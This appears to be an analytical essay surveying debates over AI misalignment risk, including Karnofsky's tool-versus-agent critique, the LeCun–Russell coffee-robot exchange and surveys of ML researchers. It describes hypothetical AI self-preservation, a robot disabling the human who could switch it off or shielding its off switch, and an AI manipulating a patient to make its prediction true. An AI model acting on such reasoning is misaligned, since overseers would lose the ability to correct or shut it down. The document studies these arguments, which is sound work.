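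Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson persuaded the other. They returned to the subject in 2017, after DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had taught itself Go in three days well enough to beat the program that defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his view, and Hanson answered that a board game with fixed rules is poor evidence about general ability. They had identified the question their disagreement depended on, whether power comes from a few insights or from accumulated knowledge, but had not agreed beforehand on what would settle it. Even if Hanson is right, much of the misalignment argument still holds, because faulty goals are still possible, though people would have years to notice and correct them.

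### Karnofsky's critique and his change of mind

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. GiveWell (2010) accepted that AI carried enormous risks and regretted that many people laughed off the subject, but did not consider the Singularity Institute a strong choice for donors. Karnofsky (2012) explained why in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would read it. They received it well, and *Holden Karnofsky*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, describes it as the most upvoted article ever posted on LessWrong.

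Karnofsky argued that an all-powerful AI would probably bring disaster even if its makers had tried hard to give it a "Friendly" goal. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof of its safety, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them. He also doubted that AI would arrive in a sudden jump, and thought more limited systems might first change the world so much that any theory of friendliness worked out in 2012 would be useless.

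Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the best action and carry it out. Karnofsky thought that programmers could build even a very intelligent system to display its results without acting on them, and that such a system would have no motive to trick anyone.

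Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) dealt mainly with this objection. He argued that displaying a plan is harder than it sounds. A chess computer's reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, and a system that proposes a cure for cancer may give reasons that no human can check. If designers reward the system for predictions that people understand and that come true, it may start choosing what to tell people for its effect on them. He borrowed an example from a LessWrong reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the system reports that death is certain. The patient despairs and dies, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the prediction correct. Yudkowsky also denied that software normally waits for approval. Cars adjust their fuel mixture without asking, and trading programs place orders in microseconds, because human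 checks would not be worthwhile. Finally, he challenged the 90% estimate, asking what Karnofsky knew in advance that all those experts would miss.

Karnofsky replied in a comment with a concrete procedure based on AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. A program would calculate AIXI's best policy, print it and answer questions about its effects. People would examine the policy, adjust the program until the result looked safe, and only then carry it out by other means. This would let them learn by experiment instead of having to perfect a theory first. Yudkowsky missed the comment at first and answered late. He said that AIXI predicts only its own sensory data, and that its programmers would not know which parts of its internal model represented which things in the world. He added that nobody knew how to give it a goal about the outside world,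 let alone have it explain what a plan would do there.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read a draft of the critique. He conceded that most of the complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or mistaken but never clearly answered in writing. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records further meetings between the two organizations in 2013 and 2014. Karnofsky brought Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei as scientific advisers to the 2013 meeting, which was about the institute's strategy.

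By 2015 Karnofsky had come to believe that misalignment was a real risk. He gives his reasons in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Karnofsky 2016), and Yudkowsky's reply plays little part in them. In 2012 he had been most struck that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's views. He assumed that the experts knew of strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state, and guessed that the difference between tools and agents was one of them. Then he moved to San Francisco in 2013, met people who worked in ML, and got the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in the subject or afraid of seeming unserious, and had no concrete reasons to dismiss it.

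*Superintelligence*, published in 2014, changed Karnofsky's view further. He had expected AI researchers to ignore the book or attack it, but Russell agreed with its central worry. The published criticisms struck Karnofsky as weak, and he saw no AI researcher make his own argument about tools. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference convinced him that there were no hidden counterarguments. Technical developments also influenced him. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and deep learning made it hard to see how a system reached its conclusions. He decided that no academic field had the relevant expertise. He was soon directing large Open Philanthropy grants to AI safety.

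Karnofsky had good reason to drop his inference from the experts' silence. But their lack of a refutation is only weak evidence that an argument is sound, since researchers who had never thought about the subject wouldn't have one either. He also writes that he became more inclined to trust arguments associated with the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, as his opinion of the community improved. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) admits that he isn't certain he was right to change his mind.

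One contributor to *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, an online discussion from April 2023, thought both men had been fairly wrong, because AI had become very general while remaining "extremely non-agentic". The claim about agency is now out of date, because companies sell the same kind of model as an agent that carries out long tasks on its own, much as Yudkowsky's remarks about the drawbacks of requiring human approval would suggest.

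### Etzioni's survey and the reply from Dafoe and Russell

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat. He objected to a survey Bostrom had relied on, because many of its respondents came from specialist conferences on AGI and the philosophy of AI. Etzioni instead asked AAAI fellows when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who answered, none expected it within ten years, 7.5% in ten to 25 years, and 67.5% in more than 25 years, while 25% said never.

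The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, although his headline was about whether it was dangerous. A person can expect superintelligence in 40 years and still be very worried about it, and Bostrom had never claimed that it was close. Their reply fully answered the headline, but it did not settle whether a problem so far off deserved much attention in 2016, the more practical part of Etzioni's case.

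Etzioni returned to the subject in 2020 and listed "canaries", developments that should warn people that human-level AI was approaching. They included self-driving cars, AI doctors and systems that could formulate their own learning problems. Few skeptics have come so close to saying publicly what would change their minds. But his canaries were signs of capability and would give no evidence about what goals a capable system might have.

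### LeCun, Russell and the coffee robot, 2019

The fullest exchange on instrumental convergence took place on Facebook. In September 2019 LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, posted an article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador for *Scientific American*. Ben Pace of LessWrong copied the discussion that followed into *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019).

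LeCun and Zador argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. In their view, evolution gave some animals that desire, and intelligence alone does not produce it, "any more than horns do". An AI, they said, would want to dominate or survive only if someone built the desire in. One commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that LeCun had never addressed the main reason for concern, that power and survival are useful for almost any goal.

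Russell offered a small proof using a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent chooses actions and collects rewards. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off on its way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best policy for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave the robot emotions or a survival instinct.

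Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human switches the robot off with probability *p*. Leaving the human alone is then worth 1 − *p* on average. If pressing the button always works and carries no penalty, it is worth 1, so the robot presses it whenever *p* is above zero.

LeCun answered that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world, where people were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and foolish enough to give it no safeguards. He listed five protections:

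- The robot's interest in survival ends once it has delivered the coffee.
- Designers would include safeguards in its objective.
- They would also build in a way to add new safeguards when unforeseen problems appeared.
- Any machine is open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person far more intelligent than itself.
- A second AI, built only to stop the first, would win if it had similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones.

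In the first of these, LeCun gave up the claim that someone has to build the drive in, since he accepted that the robot has an interest in surviving until the coffee arrives. From then on he was defending a different position, that competent engineers would keep such drives harmless. He had moved from denying the third of the five premises to denying the second and fourth.

Zador attacked the example itself. Killing people is risky, he said, because they retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. An all-powerful robot would have no need to kill anyone, since it could put a force field around its off switch. Both men's objections are easy to add to the arithmetic. If pressing the button carries a cost *r* from retaliation, and the designers subtract a penalty *h* for hurting a human, the robot presses it only when

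*p* > *r* + *h*

If the penalty for pressing the button is large enough, the agent will never press it. Russell's result holds in the world he described, as he insisted, but it depends on there being no penalty for pressing the button.

The force field is more of a problem for the skeptics because it hurts nobody, so the penalty doesn't apply, but no one can switch the robot off. Russell replied that this was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid. Richard Mallah of FLI added that designers could never list every such exception, and that companies would be under pressure to sell their systems before getting this right.

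Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, asked why anyone would build a machine that didn't share human values. Russell said people do it all the time, and gave the example of social media systems that maximize clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, since a company full of experts had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun thought it showed the opposite, because the company had noticed the bad effects and corrected them, as people do with any new technology. Both readings fit the facts, since the example shows that designers make this mistake and that they can fix it when the system doesn't resist.

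Bengio moderated the exchange and summarized both positions halfway through. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. He also asked what would happen if an AI became intelligent enough to defeat people's attempts to set its objective. LeCun said that people could build an equally powerful AI to set objectives for the first. Bengio replied that AI systems trained to judge other systems tend to be biased, so a lot more research was needed.

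LeCun ended by saying he thought they agreed that nobody can foresee every effect of a fixed objective, so people must be able to update it and must do so whenever harm appears. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that was both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to modify. This was a good statement of the crux, but only Bengio's reply follows it in the transcript. Bengio warned that as systems grow more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react.

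LeCun never explained why a system with a reason to protect its goal would accept a change to that goal, although most of his safeguards assume it would. Russell never seriously answered the proposal to use one AI to police another, which he compared to the gun lobby's view of safety. He also did not respond to LeCun's observation that orangutans, which are intelligent but not social, show no drive to dominate, even though survival and resources are useful to them too.

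The tone did not help the discussion. LeCun complained that Russell had called him stupid in a magazine interview, and Russell asked Zador whether two and two still made four. One LessWrong reader called a Facebook thread "a terrible format for a public debate". Still, within a few days the participants had moved from asking whether machines would have drives to the better question of whether people could correct them.

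### The Munk Debate

LeCun and Bengio met again in Toronto on June 22, 2023, at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate. Bengio and Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell opposed it. LeCun again said he expected engineers to build safe objectives into future systems, as they had made jet engines safe. Mitchell called the threat ungrounded speculation and recalled earlier predictions about AI that had proved wrong. Bengio and Tegmark replied that people might misuse or lose control of systems more capable than themselves, and that their opponents had offered no working plan to prevent either.

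Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, and afterward 64% did. The skeptics won under the rules because they had gained three points. A shift this small is weak evidence of persuasion, since a change in who voted could have produced it. The audience was not made up of ML researchers, and nearly two-thirds still supported the motion after hearing two leading skeptics. This fits MIRI's later view that the public is easier to convince than ML researchers are.

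### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two long essays appeared in April 2025. "AI 2027", by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario in which companies automate AI research, progress accelerates sharply and, in one of its two endings, a misaligned system kills nearly everyone. "AI as Normal Technology", by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will change the world about as gradually as electricity did. They argue that companies and public bodies take decades to reorganize around a new technology and won't hand important work to a system that has failed at less important work. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more on ordinary controls such as audits, restricted access and human oversight than on giving AI the right goals.

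AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies from the "AI 2027" side. It disputes six claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that the speed of progress has strict limits, and that control is enough without alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their position in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, with a section on why a middle ground is hard to find. They thought people committed to one worldview had trouble understanding the other.

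The two teams then wrote a joint essay, which none of the earlier opponents had tried. Some of their members had attended a workshop in July 2025 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where they spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, drafted the essay, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven points of agreement.

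Most of these depend on what they call strong AGI, meaning AI that can do almost anything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Both teams think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but that the result would not be normal at all if it arrived within the next decade. They expected AI to reach expert scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, yet none of them would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Since both sides predicted high test scores, such scores can't settle their dispute.

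They also agree that alignment is unsolved, and that current methods will keep producing misaligned systems that tests sometimes fail to catch. They think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not let today's systems control data centers or nuclear weapons. Both teams want independent audits and whistleblower protection, and think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. So the two skeptics accept much of premise 2, at least for current systems.

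The remaining disagreement is about premises 1 and 4. Kokotajlo and two of his "AI 2027" co-authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that strong AGI can't be developed in a laboratory alone, because it would need long experience of the real world. They also expect controls other than alignment to work. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think such controls will work on weaker systems but fail as AI grows more superhuman.

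The joint essay is also unusually clear about what would count against the skeptics. Narayanan and Kapoor say that strong AGI within a decade would mean their framework had failed, and that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. The two teams planned to develop early indicators of which future was arriving. Seven months after publishing rival essays, they had come close to an adversarial collaboration.

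### Where the arguments appeared

For years, researchers who wanted to examine the misalignment argument had to look for it on a mailing list, on LessWrong, in one institute's reports and in a book for general readers. ML researchers are used to judging claims by experiments and peer review, and little of this material had either. Karnofsky complained in 2012 that the Singularity Institute gave critics lower priority than people already drawn to its views, and that it seemed to attribute disagreement to other people's poorer reasoning.

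The vocabulary was also an obstacle. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which steps of the argument he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs would not automatically be nice. But he found the rest of the first step, which included the phrase "moral internalism", so full of jargon that he couldn't say whether he accepted it. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel supports the growth of AI safety as a field but wants much better analysis of the arguments before he would urge people to change careers because of them.

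In a 2024 *First Monday* article, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, scholars outside the field, examined AI safety's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They concluded that AI safety had become a community whose ways of recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. This would explain how a belief could spread without outside testing, but it does not show whether the belief is true. Other young research fields have also recruited through their own meetings and publications.

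Alignment researchers have now published a good deal of peer-reviewed work. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues published a formal model in which a robot that is unsure what its owner wants has a reason not to disable its off switch, because the owner's decision to use it is evidence of what the owner wants. The reason disappears if the robot becomes certain. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in many simple environments, keeping options open is optimal for most possible rewards, and this often includes staying switched on. Richard Ngo and two co-authors presented a version of the argument adapted to deep learning at a leading ML conference in 2024. These papers answer the complaint that nobody has submitted the argument to review, but each covers only a few of the steps, and results about ideal agents may not apply to trained ones.

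The complaint applies to the skeptics too. LeCun made his case in a magazine and on Facebook, and Narayanan and Kapoor first published theirs as an online essay. Karnofsky chose LessWrong because he believed everyone interested would see his critique there.

### Survey questions that assume the concern

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and newspapers reported that the respondents saw a 5% chance of human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) gathered objections from AI researchers. Tom Dietterich, a former AAAI president, read the questions and declined to take part. He said that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines better than humans at every task.

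That assumption can matter a lot. Someone who thinks there is only a 20% chance that people will ever build such machines, and a 5% chance of disaster if they do, puts the overall risk from them at 1%. A reader who sees only the 5% will think this person's estimate of the risk is five times higher than it is. The complaint is weaker against the question about extinction itself, which was about "future AI advances" and did not require the assumption.

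Tim van Erven, an ML researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did answer the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it asked about extinction without naming a mechanism for it. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and nobody asked them to justify their numbers. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face and a co-author of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She too had ignored her invitation, and she suspected that junior people with less email were more likely to reply.

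Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. Her team had also contacted more people and more conferences than before, in response to earlier criticism. Both are reasonable defenses of running the survey, but neither answers van Erven's objection, because surveying more people does not make a vague question clearer. Skeptics have written slanted surveys too. In his survey, Etzioni asked only when superintelligence would arrive, but his headline presented the answers as a judgment that it was safe.

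### Shared funders and friends

A few donors fund much of the work on existential risk from AI. Groups linked to effective altruism, including Open Philanthropy, have funded AI Impacts. Open Philanthropy also employed Carlsmith while he wrote his report and contributed to FLI's 2015 research grants. When the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours interviewed Karnofsky in 2023, it disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its largest funder and that his wife was the president of Anthropic. A newcomer might hear the same warning from an AI Impacts survey, Carlsmith's report and an 80,000 Hours adviser, and mistake them for independent sources even though Open Philanthropy helped pay for all three.

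This is a good reason to discount the number of organizations that agree. It is weaker evidence about the quality of their arguments. The skeptics also have interests of their own. LeCun, for example, was defending the safety of a technology his employer was building.

Grace replied to Scientific American that she had written a long piece of counterarguments to the case for extinction, and that her colleagues' views varied more than people think. The funders have also paid for opposing views. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of Carlsmith's report, including one from Thorstad, who considered the risk negligible. In 2023 it awarded $225,000 for essays that might change its thinking about AI, and several of the six winners argued that the danger was smaller than it believed. But its staff chose the questions, which were about when AGI would arrive and how likely catastrophe was, so an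 essay arguing that these were the wrong questions would have been hard to enter.

### Present harms as a side issue

That last objection comes mainly from researchers in AI ethics. In their statement against the pause letter, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors blamed the people and companies that deploy AI for its present harms, naming the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. On this view, debating whether a future machine will want to survive is a mistake because it treats the machine as the responsible party. Van Erven called vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems, and Zador had made a similar complaint in the 2019 thread.

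Grace replied that the different concerns add up to one case for being careful. Some evidence supports her. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. But the experiments measured public attitudes, and the critics are at least as concerned about research money and legislators' time. Kapoor and colleagues showed that some measures, such as audits and whistleblower protection, are useful whether the danger is a biased product or a deceptive one.

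Alignment researchers sometimes answer these charges by saying that skeptics won't engage. In January 2023 a post titled *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* proposed a joint study by an alignment researcher and a skeptic. One commenter predicted that few skeptics would care enough to do it properly, and another suggested the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who had co-written a thoughtful critique. Dietterich's and Mitchell's refusals do little to support the prediction, because they were declining a questionnaire rather than an argument, and Dietterich gave his reasons and asked for funding to assess each risk carefully. Skeptics did take part when the format gave them an equal role, first in a forecasters' adversarial collaboration and then in the essay with the "AI 2027" authors. But both projects started from the question of how dangerous advanced AI will become,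 and Gebru and her colleagues object to putting that question first.

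## The case that most researchers have not heard the argument

In 2022 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, attributed the lack of alarm among ML researchers to the fact that few of them knew the misalignment argument in any detail. He described many of them as very smart people "stuck in circa-1995 levels of discourse about AGI". If he was right, twenty years of essays, books and letters had mostly failed to reach the people who build AI, and alignment researchers would do more good by spreading the argument than by refining it.

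Bensinger's essay grew out of a Twitter discussion. Spencer Greenberg, who writes about reasoning, had asked what people thought of Kerry Vaughan, who accused the groups building AGI of recklessness for carrying on despite knowing the risks. Michael Page replied that most of them did not know the risks. Vaughan found this hard to believe of OpenAI, whose founders had talked about existential risk, and asked whether people there really discussed it so little. Page said yes, and blamed people who warn about AI risk for never having set out their case clearly. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the problem was that people resist the idea that their jobs do harm. Bensinger disagreed with both explanations.

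### Why convinced researchers keep quiet

Bensinger thought the field had plenty of introductory texts. He listed more than forty, including Omohundro's 2008 paper, *Superintelligence* and Carlsmith's report, and said that any of them should have been enough. He thought the problem was that ML researchers who found the argument convincing seldom told their colleagues.

An engineer who is alarmed by *Superintelligence* may still not mention it at work. Talk of superhuman machines sounds like science fiction, so her colleagues could think she is eccentric. They might also take it as an attack on their field. And scientists have no established way to act on such a worry, since few are used to forecasting a technology or holding back research because of its distant effects. Bensinger thinks advocates keep citing the biologists' 1975 Asilomar meeting because it was so unusual. If the engineer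 says nothing, a colleague who may have read the same book can assume that nobody else is worried.

Researchers want AI to sound important, because that makes their own work important, but they also want to sound sober. Bensinger believed they escaped this conflict by being vague. They argued about whether "AGI" was the right word, promised that AI would cure cancer without saying how, or postponed its largest effects to an unspecified "someday". Many seemed to assume what he called a Jetsons world, after the cartoon family with the robot maid. In that world, AI would take 50 to 250 years to reach human level and about as long again to move far beyond it. He thought this would look implausible as soon as anyone discussed it, because human-level AI could do AI research and speed up its own development.

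Bensinger later cited a mid-2022 survey as a sign of how much ML researchers left unsaid. The respondents had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading ML conferences, and 48% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome such as human extinction. He saw nothing like that level of worry in ML researchers' public statements. One reader doubted that the figures revealed a hidden conviction, suggesting that most ML researchers have no settled probability of extinction in mind and produce one only because they are surveyed. If so, researchers would reveal little by speaking more candidly.

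Bensinger's remedy was still for people who worry about AGI to say bluntly what they think, however odd it sounds, and to repeat the argument far more widely. He wanted to "throw a brick" through the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice without losing respect. His example, borrowed from Yudkowsky, was from 2014. On this account, Hawking's careful newspaper article had little effect, but people began to talk about AGI after Musk tweeted about *Superintelligence* and said in passing that AI researchers were "summoning the demon".

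A reader pointed out that Musk was reacting to a book by an Oxford philosopher from a university press, a very respectable source for a strange idea, while Hawking's article had come out before the book. This complicated the example, since the sober book may have made Musk's outburst possible. Bensinger agreed that the book had been extremely important, but he thought it was sober only in tone, since it discussed wilder scenarios than almost any later introduction. He had been at MIRI in 2014 and was judging the effects partly from memory.

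Bluntness may also have drawbacks that he underrated. The former laboratory researcher who remembered AI safety as a faux pas over lunch also recalled that colleagues took it as a rude suggestion that their work was harmful. They also took it as a sign that the speaker cared more about imaginary victims than about people whom technology was already hurting. Making the argument more forcefully will probably not win over an engineer who hears it that way.

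### Page's complaint and Habryka's suspicion

Page's explanation was that effective altruists usually assumed the danger instead of arguing for it, and that anyone who claims that building a certain machine will kill everyone rightly bears a heavy burden of proof.

Bensinger answered the first part with his reading list, though he admitted that somebody could write a much better introduction than any on it. He replied to the second part that people who build a machine have a duty to check it, and that the more serious a possible fault is, the less it should take to make them investigate. He said this lowers the standard for investigating a claim, not for believing it, but he thought the argument also met the higher standard for belief.

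A reader who had gone through most of the list disagreed. The reader said that many of the texts were old, which made it hard to tell whether they still applied, and that others were very long or listed ideas without organizing them into one argument. The reader suspected "a lot of assumptions and handwaves", was unsure whether they mattered, and asked Bensinger which work met the higher burden of proof. Another reader, who worked in high-frequency trading, did not find the existing arguments strong. He suspected that effective altruists accept them so widely because the people who join those discussions are already convinced. He wanted an argument that started from present computer systems.

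These complaints seriously weaken Bensinger's answer, because the number of texts is little evidence of their quality. But Page's complaint also goes too far, since Carlsmith's report was on the list and defends its premises one by one. Carlsmith's own estimates of the risk were far below certainty, however, so the clearest text available supported a much weaker conclusion than the one Page was asking advocates to prove, that everyone will die. A researcher who read the report closely could accept every step and still think Bensinger was badly wrong about the odds.

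Habryka's suspicion rested on Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. If that was the obstacle, even a very good introduction would not overcome it. Bensinger thought this motive played a small part. He said most ML researchers could talk about AGI far more than they did without coming close to having to quit, and many had other excellent job offers and cared about more than pay. He thought the conversation was still so basic that fear of losing a job was unlikely to be the next obstacle.

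Later events bear this out to some extent. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement in 2023, and few people had more money at stake. But they kept building AI, and Habryka had said only that it is hard to convince people that their jobs do more harm than good. Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and still think the world is safer with them in charge of it. Salary therefore better explains what people do about the danger than whether they see it.

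One comment on the essay suggests another explanation. An employee of a large technology company said colleagues had told them it is so hard to make ML do anything useful that they couldn't imagine a system improving itself. Such skeptics are reasoning from daily experience and need not be ignorant or biased, though that experience may or may not be a good guide to more advanced systems.

### How much Field's respondents knew

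In 2025, Field tried to measure what Bensinger had guessed at. He emailed about 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of those he invited had written papers for NeurIPS. He also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that was funding his work. Academics made up 66% of the respondents, people in industry 16%, and safety researchers 9%.

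Field asked respondents how well they knew eight terms, four from alignment research and four from ordinary ML. They chose from five answers: "never heard of it", "heard of it", "know a little", "know a fair amount", and "know it well". He counted the first two as no familiarity.

| Term, from least to most familiar | Area | All respondents with no familiarity | Academics with no familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
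| Coherent extrapolated volition | Alignment | 77% | 80% |
| Instrumental convergence | Alignment | 63% | 70% |
| Scalable oversight | Alignment | 58% | 63% |
| Empirical risk minimization | ML | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | ML | 41% | 44% |
| AI alignment problem | Alignment | 33% | 30% |
| Logistic regression | ML | 2% | 0% |
| Machine learning algorithms | ML | 0% | 0% |

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people in charge of them. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

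The abstract of Field's survey understates how many experts had heard of instrumental convergence. He writes there that only 21% "had heard of" it, but in his results 21% is the share who knew it a fair amount or well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. So at least 37% had heard of it, and the true share is higher because some of the 63% had heard the term without knowing what it meant.

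On these figures, the simplest version of Bensinger's claim was out of date by the time of Field's survey. Two-thirds of the respondents knew at least a little about the alignment problem, whereas most of the researchers Vael Gates interviewed in 2022 had not heard of AI alignment. ChatGPT and the extinction statement came out between the two studies and may have raised awareness, but the samples also differ, so nobody can say how much of the change is real. Bensinger's more careful claim, that few researchers know the argument in detail, is better supported, since a clear majority of respondents could not have explained the term "instrumental convergence".

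Field measured familiarity with terms, so respondents who did not know the term "instrumental convergence" may still have thought about the idea. For example, 43% had no familiarity with the ML term "empirical risk minimization", which means choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on its training data. Anyone who trains models does something close to this. Similarly, half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop a drive toward self-preservation, which is close to accepting instrumental convergence.

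Leo Gao, an AI researcher, ran a cruder test, which he describes in *My hobby*. In late 2024 he walked around NeurIPS asking people what "AGI" stands for, and 63% of the 38 who answered knew. Wrong guesses included "Amazon general intelligence". One reader suspected that researchers who thought the term was hype had walked off. Gao replied that only two people had left without answering, that he had not counted them, and that those who didn't know seemed confused rather than dismissive. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about half to three-quarters, and a conference crowd includes people who do no research. Still, someone who doesn't know what the abbreviation stands for has probably not read much about misalignment.

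*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports on a much larger survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?" It concludes that existential threat was not their main worry. This result is equally consistent with researchers never having heard the argument and with their having heard it but worrying more about something else.

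### Whether ignorance causes the skepticism

Field also found that the respondents who knew least were slightly less concerned. The better respondents knew instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, with a correlation of *r* = −0.23. A correlation of −1 would mean that one answer falls at a constant rate as the other rises, and 0 would mean no such pattern. Squaring the figure gives about 0.05, so familiarity with the term is associated with about 5% of the variation in answers about whether the risks are overstated.

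Respondents who were more familiar with the term "scalable oversight" were less likely to believe that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI (−0.30), and this was the strongest link with any technical belief. Of those who knew the term a fair amount or well, 15% held that belief, compared with 41% of the others. Respondents more familiar with the term were also somewhat less likely to see future AIs as tools without goals (−0.19) and somewhat more likely to expect drives toward self-preservation (0.17). Familiarity had almost no connection with agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (0.09). Those who knew more about "the AI alignment problem", the term closest to the subject as a whole, were only slightly less likely to think the risks overstated (−0.10).

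Field relates these results to his two pictures of AI. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to know less of the alignment vocabulary and to want AGI sooner, while those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent knew more of the vocabulary. He concludes that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement with the premises. However, he found the pictures by looking at which opinions went together, which does not show that researchers fall into two camps. The same pattern would appear if most people held views somewhere in between and leaned one way or the other.

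Such correlations can arise in several ways even if ignorance doesn't cause skepticism. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it and learn the terms. People who enjoy abstract arguments may be quicker both to pick up the literature and to believe it. Philosophers who specialize in religion are unusually likely to believe in God, but few people would conclude that other philosophers are atheists because they haven't read enough. Similarly, hardly anyone outside alignment research uses the phrase "instrumental convergence", so knowing it is partly a sign of having spent time among people who are worried about AI.

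Self-selection adds to the problem, since the people who replied may have been unusually interested in AI safety. Field also deliberately brought in safety researchers, who know the vocabulary from their work. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, against 3.27 for academics. Their averages on all nine opinion questions are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Even so, a handful of people who are both very well informed and very worried can produce a good part of a correlation as small as −0.23.

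Field's averages also allow a rough check of Habryka's point about salaries. If salaries explained the skepticism, people in industry should be the most skeptical, and on average they agreed slightly more than academics that the risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27). But the industry group was also small, so a gap of that size could easily be chance, and its members were less inclined than academics to say that safety work wastes time. The widest gap by far is between safety researchers, whose salaries depend on there being a danger, and everyone else.

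Nor can unfamiliarity be the whole explanation, since some forecasters studied the arguments at length and stayed unconvinced.

### A five-minute reading test

An experiment can avoid these problems by randomly assigning who reads an argument, so that people who were already worried are no more likely to read it than anyone else. Field's study included such a test, and it is the part best suited to evaluating Bensinger's claim.

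He used three very different warnings. One was an excerpt from "Of Myths and Moonshine", which Russell wrote for Edge in 2014. Another was from "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a famous essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that is mainly about other technologies. The last was from "Situational Awareness", in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes very rapid progress in the near future. The control group read a *WIRED* article about a way to block malicious uses of AI. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but no text moved opinions enough to rule out chance.

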